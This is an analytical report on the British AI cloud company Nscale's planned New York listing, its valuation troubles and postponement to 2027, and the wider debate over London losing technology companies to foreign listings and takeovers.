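Nscale would still have to follow British law on directors' pay if it listed in New York, because the Companies Act's rules cover UK companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq as well as in London. Nscale plc would have to publish a yearly report on directors' pay and let shareholders vote on its pay policy at least every three years. If they rejected the policy, the company could not simply go ahead with it.

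The two markets differ in who votes on pay and what those voters consider normal. American investors are more used to founders receiving very large share awards, particularly when the awards depend on growth. But Nscale's largest shareholders would have a lot of influence wherever it listed. Aker's chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, is vice-chair of Nscale's board, and a vote against Payne's pay would be hard to win without Aker's support.

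Pay therefore favours New York slightly, and more for Payne personally than for the company. There is no evidence that it influenced the decision.

### Had reform removed the regulatory case for New York?

By the time Nscale filed publicly, reforms in London had removed most of New York's advantage. The old London rules could have excluded Nscale because of its age, and might have required awkward shareholder votes on its dealings with Aker. Britain also treated IPO forecasts more leniently than the United States did. New York's remaining advantages were mainly that Nscale would avoid the stamp duty London charges after the third year of listing, and that investors there were more tolerant of repeated share sales. These have to be weighed against the risk of lawsuits and the work of reporting as an American company.

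The reforms may still have come too late to affect the decision. When Nscale sent its first draft to the SEC, the stamp duty exemption was less than three months old and the new prospectus rules were four weeks old. Nscale's lawyers had no record of how the FCA would treat forecasts from a young company with large losses, or how English courts would apply the new protection. American law was harsher but more familiar, and banks had already taken CoreWeave public under it.

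The source who explained the decision to Koopman cited capital and specialist investors, not regulation or tax. This is believable because Nscale was willing to accept stricter disclosure requirements and a greater risk of lawsuits to reach those investors.

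## What happened when Nscale took its offer to American investors?

The investors Nscale hoped to find in New York reportedly valued it at roughly half to two-thirds of the $30 billion it wanted, and by early December it had put off the listing until 2027. That fits poorly with the explanation from City AM's source, who said Nscale chose New York for its money and specialist investors. But Nscale had not set a price, so nobody had formally turned it down, and investors were also backing away from other data centre companies at the time, including one that planned to list in Singapore.

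### Doubts about unbuilt data centres

After the filing appeared on 18 September, the press focused on how little Nscale had built. The Week called its potential "untested", and The Information argued that the unbuilt data centres undercut the $35 billion valuation.

Investors also had an earlier forecast to compare with the accounts. In March, The Information had reported that documents Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's Series C round forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming that one pending deal went through. The round valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, about ten times the 2026 forecast. CoreWeave was then worth a similar multiple of its actual revenue.

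Nscale is very unlikely to meet that forecast. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $307.5 million, so it would need almost $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter, about seven times its third-quarter revenue. The 2027 figure looks even harder to reach, because all the contracts Nscale had signed by the end of August would bring in only about $18 billion a year once fully running. The forecast may have included the capacity at Monarch that Microsoft later decided not to rent.

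### The $16 billion to $19 billion range

In mid-October Bloomberg reported that some investors thought a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion was more likely to attract buyers, according to 张. That is 37% to 47% below $30 billion. American rules let a company sound out large institutions before its roadshow, which is presumably how these investors gave their view. They had a reason to suggest a low figure because they might buy the shares. The report doesn't identify them or show that they were all American.

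The table compares the range with the lower of Nscale's two reported targets. The third-quarter figures became public in November, so investors did not have them when they suggested the range.

| Measure | At $16bn | At $19bn | At $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of actual revenue, July 2025 to June 2026 ($163m) | 98 | 116 | 184 |
| Multiple of first-half revenue, doubled ($281m) | 57 | 68 | 107 |
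| Multiple of third-quarter revenue, times four ($668m) | 24 | 28 | 45 |
| Price per dollar of contracted revenue | 15 cents | 18 cents | 29 cents |

Even the lower valuations were generous compared with CoreWeave's IPO, when investors paid 12 times the previous year's revenue. They look much less generous when measured against contracts, for which CoreWeave's investors paid about 85 cents per dollar. The investors valuing Nscale evidently gave it some credit for growth, but not much for capacity it had yet to build.

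The range was slightly higher than the $14.6 billion valuation from March, but Nscale's existing owners would probably have lost money on paper. The next table assumes the valuations include all the new money and Nscale raises $3 billion in the IPO. It also uses made-up discounts for holders of the $3.36 billion of convertible notes: 20% at the two lower valuations and 15% at $30 billion.

| | At $16bn | At $19bn | At $30bn |
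|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of IPO investors | 19% | 16% | 10% |
| Stake of noteholders | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Stake of everyone else | 55% | 62% | 77% |
| Value of everyone else's shares | $8.8bn | $11.8bn | $23.0bn |

At either of the lower valuations, existing owners' shares would together be worth less than the whole company was in March. If the investors meant Nscale's value before the IPO money came in, the figures in the last row would be $3 billion higher, and only the top of the range would match the March valuation. This gave Nscale's owners a strong reason to wait.

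Nscale's filing had been public for more than the required fifteen days, but the company was still answering the SEC's comments and had not started its roadshow. Some of the early delay may therefore have had nothing to do with price.

### Microsoft declines more capacity in Texas

Microsoft had meanwhile become a less certain source of growth. It confirmed on 19 October that it had withdrawn from Nscale's planned data centre at Loughton, according to AFP's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). On 5 November the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft had also rejected an option to rent more computing power in Texas. Reuters said in *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK's Nscale, FT reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify this, but it later found a source who confirmed it.

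When Nscale announced its Texas campus in October 2025, it planned to start with about 240 megawatts and 104,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft. Microsoft had an option to add another 700 megawatts from late 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). This would have almost quadrupled the power Microsoft was renting there, and the *Financial Times* estimated that it could have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale.

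Reuters' source said Microsoft made the decision months before Nscale's September filing, so it can't have been a reaction to the trouble with the IPO. The decision also did not affect the existing Texas contract. Nscale had left optional extensions out of the $43.8 billion it expected from Microsoft, so its contracted revenue stayed the same. The source added that Nscale was discussing the spare capacity with several other large customers.

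The news still mattered because a buyer at $30 billion would be paying partly for contracts that Nscale had yet to sign, and an expansion by Microsoft, its most established customer, was one of the likelier ones. Microsoft had now turned down capacity at Monarch, Loughton and the Texas campus. 张 cites a Bloomberg report that it also declined a $3 billion cloud contract with Oracle in June. Oracle is much bigger and older than Nscale, so Microsoft's caution probably reflected more than doubts about one young supplier.

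Finding another customer may not be enough to get the rest of the Texas campus built. EconoTimes reports that in early November the state's governor-elect promised to halt approvals for data centres until a legislative session had considered residents' interests. Whether the halt would affect Nscale depends on which approvals it already has.

### The move to 2027

On 10 November, *The Telegraph* reported that Nscale's executives were considering pausing the IPO until the following year. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale then amended its filing with contract figures dated 12 November, so it had not abandoned its plans.

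Reports on 3 and 4 December said that Nscale had moved the IPO to 2027. 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans, who said Nscale was considering the first quarter, most likely March, though the date could change or even be brought forward. The article attributes the delay to investors' weakening confidence in AI infrastructure. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) also cites the obstacles Nscale had met in building data centres in Britain and Norway.

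A March IPO would give investors more evidence than they had in September. Under American rules, a company in Nscale's position that goes public after mid-February normally has to include audited accounts for the previous year. Investors could then compare Nscale's full-year 2026 revenue with the $1.5 billion it forecast in March. Even if fourth-quarter revenue were twice that of the third, the total would be only about $640 million. But Nscale would also have had several more months to bring new capacity into service.

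### Other companies had the same trouble

张 counts Nscale's as the fifth data centre offering to run into difficulty in less than a month. The other four were:

| Company | Planned offering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank | IPO valuing it at more than $50bn | Investors resisted the price in September; SB Energy postponed it |
| Firmus, an Australian rival of Nscale | IPO | Firmus cut the price by 25%, then withdrew |
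| Vitro, part of the Philippine telecoms group PLDT | Listing of a data centre property trust | PLDT's subsidiary moved it to 2027 |
| AirTrunk, owned by the American investment firm Blackstone | $1.5bn listing of a property trust in Singapore | AirTrunk raised the yield to about 6%, then moved it to 2027 |

Vitro and AirTrunk were offering real estate investment trusts, which own property and pay most of the rent to shareholders. The yield is the yearly payment per share divided by the share price, so raising it usually means selling the shares for less. A trust that pays out $60 million a year is worth $1.2 billion at a 5% yield and $1 billion at 6%. These trusts normally depend on rent from existing buildings, which makes them less risky than Nscale, yet both companies decided to wait.

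Shares in CoreWeave, the neocloud that American investors know best, were also falling. After the falls in October, investors sold CoreWeave and Nebius shares heavily again in November. In early December, both stocks were still far below their earlier highs, according to 东方财富网.

Lenders were even more pessimistic. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, reached a record in October. 张 reports that it implied a 63% chance of default within five years, or about 18% a year if the risk stays constant. A simple formula connects this to the price:

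yearly premium ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the debt that lenders would lose

On the common assumption that lenders would lose 60% in a default, the premium is about 11% a year, or $1.1 million to insure $10 million of debt. The 63% is higher than the chance of default that sellers of this insurance expected, because they also charge for taking the risk. But it was a very bad sign for Nscale, which is smaller than CoreWeave and needs to borrow many times what it has borrowed so far.

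### Good judgement or a bad mood?

The City AM source could still be right despite the low valuation. Investors who understand AI infrastructure know which questions to ask, and Nscale had some poor answers. Only about 4% of its active and contracted capacity was running, its Glomfjord site was late, its financing for the Anthropic contract was not in place, and its revenue was far behind the March forecast. On this view, New York's specialist investors valued Nscale low because they understood its business, and Nscale had wrongly expected that understanding to make them enthusiastic.

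The noteholders' terms support this. In September they negotiated a discount that would grow if Nscale's valuation was below $30 billion, so they had prepared for a disappointing price before the October reports. They still invested, in a round that closed three days after SB Energy's trouble began. Nscale could raise American capital, at least with that protection for investors and with its main chip supplier taking part.

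Goldman Sachs's credit analysts also argued that capital had become more selective in the wider market, and that investors were separating companies able to pay for their own growth from those that relied on continued financing. Nscale clearly belongs to the second group. Goldman is one of the banks running Nscale's IPO, so its analysts had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

But investors were also marking down much stronger businesses. According to 张, American-listed semiconductor companies fell from about 29 times forecast profits in the summer to about 17 times in October. That 41% drop is near the middle of the 37% to 47% that investors wanted to take off the $30 billion valuation Nscale hoped for. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a change in market prices and the other is the gap between Nscale's hopes and investors' suggestions. Still, most large chip companies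 are profitable and have been selling products for decades, so doubts about unbuilt data centres can't fully explain why their valuations fell so far.

Market sentiment seems to explain the postponement better than Nscale's weaknesses do. Nearly all of those weaknesses were visible in its September filing, and investors had accepted similar ones when AI shares were rising. They would probably have challenged the $30 billion target in any market because it was so high relative to revenue, but in the summer Nscale might have accepted a compromise valuation and gone ahead with the listing.

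This weakens the case for New York that Nscale could have made in February. Its best financial argument was that it would need to raise money repeatedly, as Nebius had done easily in September 2025. A year later, the same investors demanded about 15% on one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, despite CoreWeave's long experience with them. New York may offer a neocloud more money than London over a decade, but Nscale has construction deadlines and can't always wait for investors to become optimistic again.

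### How long can Nscale wait?

Nscale can stay private for now, but it needs new money in 2027 whether it lists or not. It had earlier said that its resources would last at least twelve months. In November it instead told investors that it would need additional financing the following year, according to 东方财富网. Justin Osofsky, its chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete.

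The change came soon after Nscale had raised billions of dollars, which suggests it is spending quickly. It lost about $670 million in the third quarter, and a quarterly loss excludes most of the cost of new buildings and chips, which companies spread over several years in their accounts. The postponement also means the convertible notes will remain debt for longer.

Nscale could also lose the Anthropic contract if it fails to secure the financing. People familiar with the plans told reporters that the IPO would give it access to more sources of debt, so a delay of a few months could hold up far more money than the $3 billion Nscale hoped to raise.

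张 thinks Nscale can either accept a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion or look for private money again. Private investors had become cautious too. Blue Owl, which has backed Nscale, could not find outside money for a $4 billion data centre project elsewhere. Nvidia was discussing credit guarantees for Nscale's deal with Anthropic, according to a headline listed in ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). A guarantee would make it easier for Nscale to borrow, but Nscale would depend even more on Nvidia, its main supplier.

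If it went public, Nscale might also have to compete for investors with Anthropic, one of its customers. 张 points out that Anthropic had listing plans of its own in October and was nearly the only AI company for which the IPO market still looked open. A fund that wants to invest more in AI may prefer Anthropic's shares to Nscale's, since 43% of Nscale's contracted revenue comes from Anthropic.

### Would London have done better?

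London would probably not have protected Nscale from any of this, since many of the buyers there would have been the same American institutions. AirTrunk's experience in Singapore suggests that choosing another exchange would not have avoided the problem. If London investors had also applied Rathbones's 22% discount, the range would have been about $12.5 billion to $14.8 billion.

London's working capital statement would have made the money problem at least as visible. London's protection for forecasts might also have encouraged Nscale to publish its own projections, and if these had resembled the ones from March, investors would already have seen the company miss them.

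The best argument for London is that Nscale's bankers, with no listed neocloud to point to and a smaller market for new shares, might have advised a lower price or a smaller offering from the start. An IPO at $15 billion in the spring would have looked disappointing at the time but fairly good by December. But Nscale could have asked for less in New York too, and in the spring it did not yet have accounts showing its later growth.

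The December reports are about the date of the IPO, not a change of exchange. Switching to London would be legally simple for a company with an English parent, but Nscale would need an FCA-approved prospectus and would have to start again with a new group of investors. That would be hard to finish by March, and the work it has done for the SEC since February would be much less useful.

Adding a London listing to the one in New York is more realistic. Even valued at $16 billion, or about £12 billion, Nscale would probably be large enough for the FTSE 100. But London's lighter rules for second listings apply only to companies incorporated abroad, so Nscale would have to follow the full rules in London as well as those in New York. Aker would also come under the Takeover Code's 30% limit.

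## Is London losing its technology companies, and what does that cost Britain?

Koopman described Nscale's decision as another setback for London's efforts to persuade fast-growing technology companies to list at home. London's stock market is shrinking, mainly because buyers take over its companies and much less because companies leave for New York. A foreign listing costs Britain fairly little directly if the company keeps its staff and head office in the country. The indirect cost is harder to measure and could be larger, because each company that lists elsewhere gives the next one less reason to choose London.

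### Three ways to lose a company

A British company can hold its IPO abroad and never join the London market, as Nscale plans to do. A company that already trades in London can move its primary listing elsewhere, as the payments company Wise did in 2026. Or a buyer can take over a London-listed company and remove its shares from the exchange. In a takeover, shareholders decide whether to accept the buyer's price, and that decision may have nothing to do with New York.

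Norman (2026), in *London Stock Exchange faces ‘material depopulation’*, gives recent counts for all three, partly from the investment bank Peel Hunt:

| Since the start of 2023 | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| UK companies that held their IPO abroad | 7 | Not given |
| Companies that moved their listing out of London | 7 | About £120bn |
| Bids of more than £100m for London-listed companies | 166 | More than £180bn |
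| London IPOs of more than £100m, for comparison | 11 | £6bn |

There were almost twelve bids for every company that moved or listed abroad, although some of the bids will have failed. The gap is much narrower by value, because the companies that moved were very large.

Wright and colleagues counted 51 UK companies, worth $272 billion, that moved to the American market between 2015 and 2024. They included both IPOs in New York and changes of primary listing, so their count combines the first two groups. In the same decade, private owners bought 1,013 listed companies across Europe, according to Global Trading's *Firms ditch European listings for private ownership*. That number excludes purchases by other listed companies, such as the American delivery firm DoorDash's takeover of Deliveroo in 2025.

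People often treat the three groups as one. City AM's *London Stock Exchange suffers biggest exodus in 15 years* reported that 88 companies left London's main market or moved their primary listing in 2024, while only 18 joined. Many of the 88 left because of takeovers. But Semafor's *London's transplants find US investors a tough crowd* (2025) described all 88 as leaving for New York. That would be far more in one year than Wright and colleagues found in ten years.

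### Arm: bought first, then listed abroad

Arm belongs to two of these groups. Its shares traded in London for 18 years until SoftBank bought the company in 2016, and London failed to win the listing back in 2023.

The government tried hard to win Arm back. In March 2023 Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, announced that after months of talks with ministers and the FCA, Arm and SoftBank had decided that listing only in the United States was "the best path forward", but he gave little further explanation. The Next Web's *Why tech companies are snubbing the London Stock Exchange* (2025) attributes the choice to the size of the American market and its investors' money. Press reports at the time also blamed London's rules on deals between a company and a major shareholder, which the FCA relaxed in 2024.

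Although Arm's shares traded in New York, the company kept its English parent company and its Cambridge head office, and promised to open another site in Bristol. British engineers therefore continued to design its chips.

British savers lost from Arm's absence from the London market, but mostly because of SoftBank's takeover. SoftBank paid $32 billion for a company that was worth about $150 billion by September 2025. The earlier shareholders had nine years to invest that money elsewhere, but few investments would have done as well. The 2023 decision to list Arm in New York mattered less to savers because SoftBank sold only about a tenth of the company in the IPO. Arm's value rose by roughly $95 billion over the next two years, and about nine-tenths of that gain would have gone to SoftBank wherever the shares traded.

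### Wise: a move from London to Nasdaq

Wise is the clearest recent case of a technology company that listed in London and then left. Two Estonians founded it in London to make international money transfers cheaper. It listed there in July 2021 at a valuation of $11 billion. In June 2025 it announced that it would move its primary listing, and on 11 May 2026 it began trading on Nasdaq, keeping a secondary listing in London.

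Wise's chief executive, Kristo Käärmann, said some shareholders wanted to own more of the company but couldn't, because "there is not enough trading volume for them in our shares", according to The Next Web's *Wise left London for Nasdaq*. Wise's chair, David Wells, gave a second reason for the move in American Banker's *Wise debuts Nasdaq listing*, calling the United States the biggest market opportunity for Wise's products. Wise had also applied for an American bank charter, which could eventually give it direct access to the Federal Reserve's payment systems.

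Class A shareholders cast nearly 91% of their votes for the move. However, Wise had combined it with a ten-year extension of the extra votes attached to its class B shares, so the result is an imperfect measure of how much investors wanted to leave London. Käärmann's co-founder, Taavet Hinrikus, who owned about 5% of the shares through his investment firm, called the plans "inappropriate and unfair", according to Alliance News' *Plans to move Wise primary listing to US approved* (2026).

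Wise's move to a US listing was expensive, though less so than the fall in its profit suggests. *Wise profit slides as costs racks up from US listing* (Norman, 2026) reports that pre-tax profit fell 8% to $660 million in the year to March 2026. General and administrative costs, which include some of the cost of moving, rose by about $109 million, roughly a fifth of the total increase in costs. Most of the rest went on marketing, technology and serving more customers.

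Wise's shares fell 30% in the six months after they opened on Nasdaq at $15.96. Two executives sold some at about $11.10 in early November, according to Investegate's *Director/PDMR Shareholding*. The fall is disappointing for a company whose revenue had grown by nearly a fifth, but nobody knows how the shares would have done if London had remained the main market.

Wise may not keep its secondary listing in London for long. The betting company Flutter moved its primary listing to New York in 2024 and announced in June 2026 that it would leave London altogether that August. Days later Ferguson, which had moved in 2022, said it would also leave London to cut costs and simplify its governance, according to Reuters' *UK Market Exodus*. A secondary listing therefore does little to stop a company from leaving London completely.

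### London's IPO market in 2025 and 2026

London's IPO market recovered a little in 2025 from a very low level. Companies raised about £2.1 billion in 23 listings, up 170% from £777.7 million in 2024, according to City AM's *London Stock Exchange poised for IPO rebound in 2026* (2026). Anna Wise's *London’s stock market records best year for new listings since 2021* reports 11 IPOs that raised £1.9 billion. Much of the difference comes from which listings are counted, since PwC's *London has strongest year for IPOs since 2021* (2025) excludes closed-end funds and anything that raised less than $5 million.

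Most of the money came in the last three months of the year. Even that quarter's total was about a third below the quarterly average for the previous decade, according to City AM's *London IPO market saw tepid recovery in 2025*.

Seven London IPOs raised £577 million in the first half of 2026, up from £183 million a year earlier, but most of the money went to one seller, Uzbekistan's national investment fund, which sold shares in London and Tashkent in May. EY's *UK IPO market shows early signs of revival amid global growth* (2026) treated the increase as a sign of recovery, but the other six IPOs raised at most about £135 million between them, less than London's IPOs raised in the first half of 2025. That estimate uses the lowest reported figure for the fund's sale, $600 million, and other reports put it as high as $692 million.

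London then had only one IPO in the third quarter, by 1947 Oil & Gas, which raised £29.8 million on AIM, the exchange's junior market. This brought the total for the first nine months to £606.9 million, according to *London listings fall to lowest levels since 2023* (Grice, 2026). That was less than half of one per cent of the worldwide total, which *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (Investment Week, 2026) puts at $227.3 billion, the most since 2021.

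London does better on other measures. In the first half of 2026 it had more than twice as many share offerings as the next most active European market, and companies on AIM raised over 50% more than a year earlier, according to RPC's *London equity markets show renewed momentum in H1 2026* (2026). These figures include sales of new shares by companies that have already listed. London is still good at raising money for those companies, as National Grid's share sale showed, but much weaker at attracting new listings.

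London had its biggest IPO in five years in October, when Airtel Money, an African payments company based in Dubai, listed at a value of £5.3 billion. It had planned to raise at least $800 million, nearly as much as all London IPOs had raised in the previous nine months.

Airtel Money's chief executive, Ian Ferrao, told City AM that the company had considered many exchanges, including American ones, and chose London for its "deep pools of capital". Nscale's unnamed source gave almost the same reason for choosing New York. Both statements could be true, because the two companies needed different amounts of money from different investors. Conchie (2026), in *Will Airtel Money kickstart London’s IPO pipeline?*, adds that Middle Eastern exchanges were the most serious alternative and that the conflict in the region probably counted against them. Airtel Money's parent company had also listed in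 London in 2019, and its shares had risen by around 350%.

Airtel Money's choice is good evidence that London can compete for companies from emerging markets, but much weaker evidence that it can compete for British technology companies with American customers.

### Which companies still choose London or Europe?

British technology companies are divided over where to list. Revolut, a banking app valued at $75 billion in a 2025 share sale, has confirmed that it will list on Nasdaq, and would be a bigger loss to London than Nscale. Monzo, a rival, has left the United States to concentrate on Europe and is preparing a London IPO. The payments company Zilch has signalled that it will list in 2027.

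Quantexa, a London company whose AI software helps banks and governments detect fraud, has not decided where to list. Crowley reports in *British data group Quantexa exploring UK or US IPO* that its chief executive, Vishal Marria, told Reuters it could list in Britain, the United States or both. He said America offered a deeper pool of capital and possibly a higher valuation. Marria sees these advantages in New York even though Quantexa was worth about $2.6 billion when it last raised money, less than a tenth of the valuation Nscale hopes for.

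SumUp, which provides card readers and other payment services to small businesses, received different advice. Its advisers recommended listing in Europe because only a small part of its revenue comes from the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Europe’s IPO Hopefuls Are Now Thinking Twice About Going Abroad* (2025).

The reasoning behind such advice is that American fund managers have thousands of companies to choose from, and are more likely to study one whose customers and competitors they already know. American sales can also help a company join some American indices, which brings in index funds. A company with few American sales may pay for a New York listing and then get little attention. But Rasmussen found no sign that American revenue itself raises a company's valuation, so such revenue may do more to attract interest than to increase the price.

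The test gives different results for Nscale's past and future business. China's ByteDance provided most of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and all of Nscale's running data centres are in Europe. On those facts, SumUp's advisers might have told Nscale to stay in Europe too. But its contracts favour the United States, since Anthropic's contract at Monarch alone accounts for 43% of contracted revenue and Microsoft is renting capacity in Texas.

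When Nscale sent its first draft to the SEC in February 2026, it had only the Microsoft contracts, so the test supported New York less strongly than it did by September.

Wright and colleagues found that companies also move because their peers are in America or because they have outgrown their home market. The first reason is Nscale's best justification for New York, since its closest peers, CoreWeave and Nebius, both trade on Nasdaq and already did in February. Nscale's size is a weaker reason, because London already has several companies worth far more than $35 billion.

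### Do British pension funds explain London's weakness?

The most common explanation in Britain is that British pension funds have stopped buying UK shares. They now put less than 5% of their money into them, compared with 50% in 2001, according to Morningstar's *Why Is the UK Stock Market Shrinking?* (2026). According to this argument, having fewer local buyers lowers share prices, so companies list elsewhere and foreign bidders can buy British companies cheaply.

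Two changes in pensions caused much of the decline. Older British schemes promised workers a pension based on their salary. As employers closed these schemes to new members, the schemes sold shares and bought government bonds, which better match the fixed pensions they owe. Newer schemes, where the pension depends on how the investments perform, mostly buy shares from around the world.

A holding of less than 5% in UK shares is lower than it used to be, but it isn't obviously too low. UK companies make up about 4% of the MSCI World, an index of shares in developed countries, down from 11% in 2000, according to MoneyWeek's *Is the London Stock Exchange in peril?*. If a fund keeps half its money in shares and a tenth of those shares are British, it has 5% of its total in UK shares. The British portion of its shares is then two and a half times the UK's portion of the index.

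More pension money in UK shares would probably have done little directly to keep Nscale in London. If Nscale had listed there at £26 billion, with a tenth of its shares available to trade, it would have made up about 0.1% of the FTSE 100, which was worth about £2.4 trillion in June 2026. If pension funds had put another £100 billion into the index's companies in proportion to their size, about £110 million would have gone into Nscale, only 5% of what it wanted to raise.

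Fund managers who choose their own shares could have bought more, and £100 billion of new demand might have raised valuations across the market. The pension explanation is therefore more convincing for London's established companies than for Nscale, which wanted investors who understood AI data centres. More money in funds that track the FTSE 100 would not have given it those investors.

### What the government and the exchange have tried

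The 2024 listing reforms and the three-year stamp duty exemption make London more attractive to new companies. Other measures aim to increase demand for shares, but many help London-listed companies only indirectly.

In May 2025, 17 pension providers signed the Mansion House Accord, a voluntary promise to put 10% of their main workplace funds into private assets, such as infrastructure and unlisted companies, by 2030, with half of that money going to Britain. This could help young British companies grow, but also help them stay private for longer.

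From April 2027, the government will also cut the amount people under 65 can put into tax-free cash savings accounts to £12,000 a year. It hopes they will buy shares instead. Those shares do not have to be British, and a saver who buys a world index fund will put most of the money into American shares.

Since April 2026, investors in AIM shares have received 50% relief from inheritance tax, down from 100%. Morningstar reports that analysts are concerned this has taken money away from small companies that might later have joined London's main market.

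The London Stock Exchange's main experiment is PISCES, a system for trading shares in private companies at set times. It lets staff and early investors sell some of their shares without an IPO. By September 2026 it was about to host its third technology company (Grice, 2026, *London Stock Exchange's Pisces market set to host third tech deal*). The exchange hopes these companies will later list in London, but PISCES also removes one reason to list, because staff can already sell their shares.

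EY (2026) concluded in January that the listing reforms were beginning to have "a tangible impact". But EY advises companies on IPOs, so it benefits from optimism about them, and only eight IPOs followed in the next nine months. The professional services firm PwC blamed uncertainty caused by the conflict in the Middle East, which presumably put some companies off. However, companies elsewhere faced the same uncertainty, and global IPO proceeds still reached a five-year high.

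Nicolas Moura of the data company PitchBook is more hopeful, and thinks the reforms and a better economy have created the best conditions in years. Companies usually spend many months preparing an IPO, so some of the effects may not have appeared yet. So far the reforms have removed obstacles but haven't led to many listings by British technology companies.

Andy Burnham's government took office in July 2026, two months before Nscale's filing. In Koopman's *AI Minister* (2026), published that July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for more visas for top engineers and said Britain must do more to help technology companies grow at home. Neither ministers nor the London Stock Exchange appear to have commented on Nscale's choice since the filing.

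David Schwimmer, chief executive of the exchange's parent company, has defended London in general, telling The Independent that he felt "very confident about the direction of travel". But by September, City advisers were warning ministers that "complacency is not a viable option" after foreign and private buyers agreed to take over three more companies on one day, according to Lyon (2026), in *Fresh stock market raid sparks clarion call for action*.

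### What does Britain lose when a company lists abroad?

Much of the loss falls on the City of London. If Nscale raised $3 billion and paid its banks 3%, they would earn $90 million. American banks would have taken a large part of that even in a London IPO, because Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan would probably have led it, but their London offices would have done more of the work. British lawyers still get some of the work, since Nscale has an English parent company.

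The exchange would lose fees from the listing and from trading. But its owner, the London Stock Exchange Group, mostly sells financial data. The group could do well while the London stock market declined, so its results are a poor guide to the market's health.

Tax is easier to estimate. If taxable trades covered a fifth of Nscale's shares each year, a London listing at £26 billion would produce stamp duty of:

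£26 billion × 20% × 0.5% = £26 million a year

The government would collect this only from the fourth year, because of the exemption. On the same assumptions, the £120 billion of companies that have moved since 2023 would mean about £120 million a year in lost revenue. That is a small loss for a government that spends more than £1 trillion a year.

The tax on Nscale's British staff could be worth about as much to the Treasury as the stamp duty from a London listing. On a salary of £100,000, the employee and employer together pay about £46,000 a year in income tax and national insurance. If Nscale's 400 to 500 British jobs paid that much on average, the total would be about £18 million to £23 million. The company doubled its London office space in August, making room for another 300 people (Grice, 2026, *Nscale files for $35bn US listing*). If it filled that space with staff on similar pay,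 the tax would exceed the stamp duty.

British savers could still buy the shares. Nscale plans to offer some to the British public during the IPO through RetailBook, an online service for share sales, and anyone could buy them in New York afterwards. Savers can also hold New York shares in a tax-free account. People who own funds that track the FTSE 100 are the most likely to miss out, because those funds could not buy Nscale.

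Savers lose much more when a company stays private than when it lists in New York, because most of them can't buy shares in a private company. LexisNexis' *Market Standards Trend Report* includes the argument that large institutions now receive nearly all the gains from fast-growing companies.

The loss of analysts and specialist investors is probably more serious. Banks and fund managers employ people to study an industry when there are enough companies to follow. If London has no large AI companies, few people there will specialise in them, and the next AI company will have a reason to leave. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell argues that the reverse can also happen, with a few strong technology companies acting as a "magnet" for others.

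CoreWeave and Nebius probably had that effect on Nscale. If Nscale had listed in London, a later British neocloud would have had a company there to compare itself with. But Nscale would have taken the risk of going first, while other companies got much of the benefit.

Sean Reddington, co-founder of the British technology company Thrive, argues that if successful companies list in America, venture capital investors will want start-ups to plan to do the same, which could draw capital and talent out of Britain. That is plausible, but foreign investors also bring money in. Nscale, which has hundreds of staff in Britain, has grown mostly on foreign capital.

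### Do head offices follow the listing?

The cost to Britain would be much higher if companies moved their head offices after their shares. Four well-known cases have turned out differently:

| Company | Main exchange | Domicile | Head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Nasdaq, since 2023 | England | Cambridge |
| Wise | Nasdaq, since 2026 | Jersey, formerly England | London |
| Flutter | New York Stock Exchange, since 2024 | Ireland | New York, formerly Dublin |
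| Ferguson | New York Stock Exchange, since 2022 | Delaware, formerly Jersey | Virginia, formerly England |

BusinessCloud and Alliance News both describe Wise as a London company, although The Next Web called it "Austin-headquartered" after its move. Wise plans to base its American bank in Austin. It changed its domicile by putting a Jersey company at the top of the group to make the new listing easier. Jersey is a British Crown dependency with its own company law, so this did not make Wise an American company. Wise has more than 750 staff in the United States, and that number could grow if regulators approve the bank.

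Flutter and Ferguson both had large American businesses before they moved their listings and head offices. Flutter owns FanDuel, America's best-known online betting company. Ferguson sold its British business in 2021 and kept only its North American operations. The change of exchange looks more like a result of each company's shift to America than its cause.

Arm is the most encouraging precedent for Britain, but Nscale may become more like Ferguson. Arm designs chips and licenses the designs, so its most valuable people can stay in Cambridge while customers make the chips elsewhere. Nscale's value is in its physical sites, and if it builds all of Monarch, most of its assets and many of its operating staff will be in the United States. Its executives might then find it convenient to work there too, wherever its shares traded.

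Nscale is domiciled in England and appeals to European customers as a British company, and both could keep it in Britain. A London listing would have given it a third reason to stay, but a fairly weak one, since Ferguson had a London listing and still moved to the United States.

### Decline or an ordinary choice?

The case that London is in decline rests on more than a few famous departures. The number of companies on the exchange fell from about 2,365 in 2015 to just over 1,560 in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The share of UK companies that chose to list at home fell from 71% in 2019 to 46% in 2025, Morningstar reports, citing PitchBook. Charles Hall of Peel Hunt has warned that companies are increasingly mobile and that Britain can't rely on "home-grown sentiment".

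On this view, low valuations in London encourage both takeovers and foreign listings. Charlie Farber of PitchBook thinks American private equity firms treat the London exchange as "a source of underpriced assets". The American firm Veritas offered 41% more than the market price when it agreed to buy Bodycote, an engineering company listed in London since 1972. If investors in London routinely undervalue companies by that much, a growing company has good reason to list elsewhere. But buyers pay a premium in New York too, because they have to persuade shareholders to give up control.

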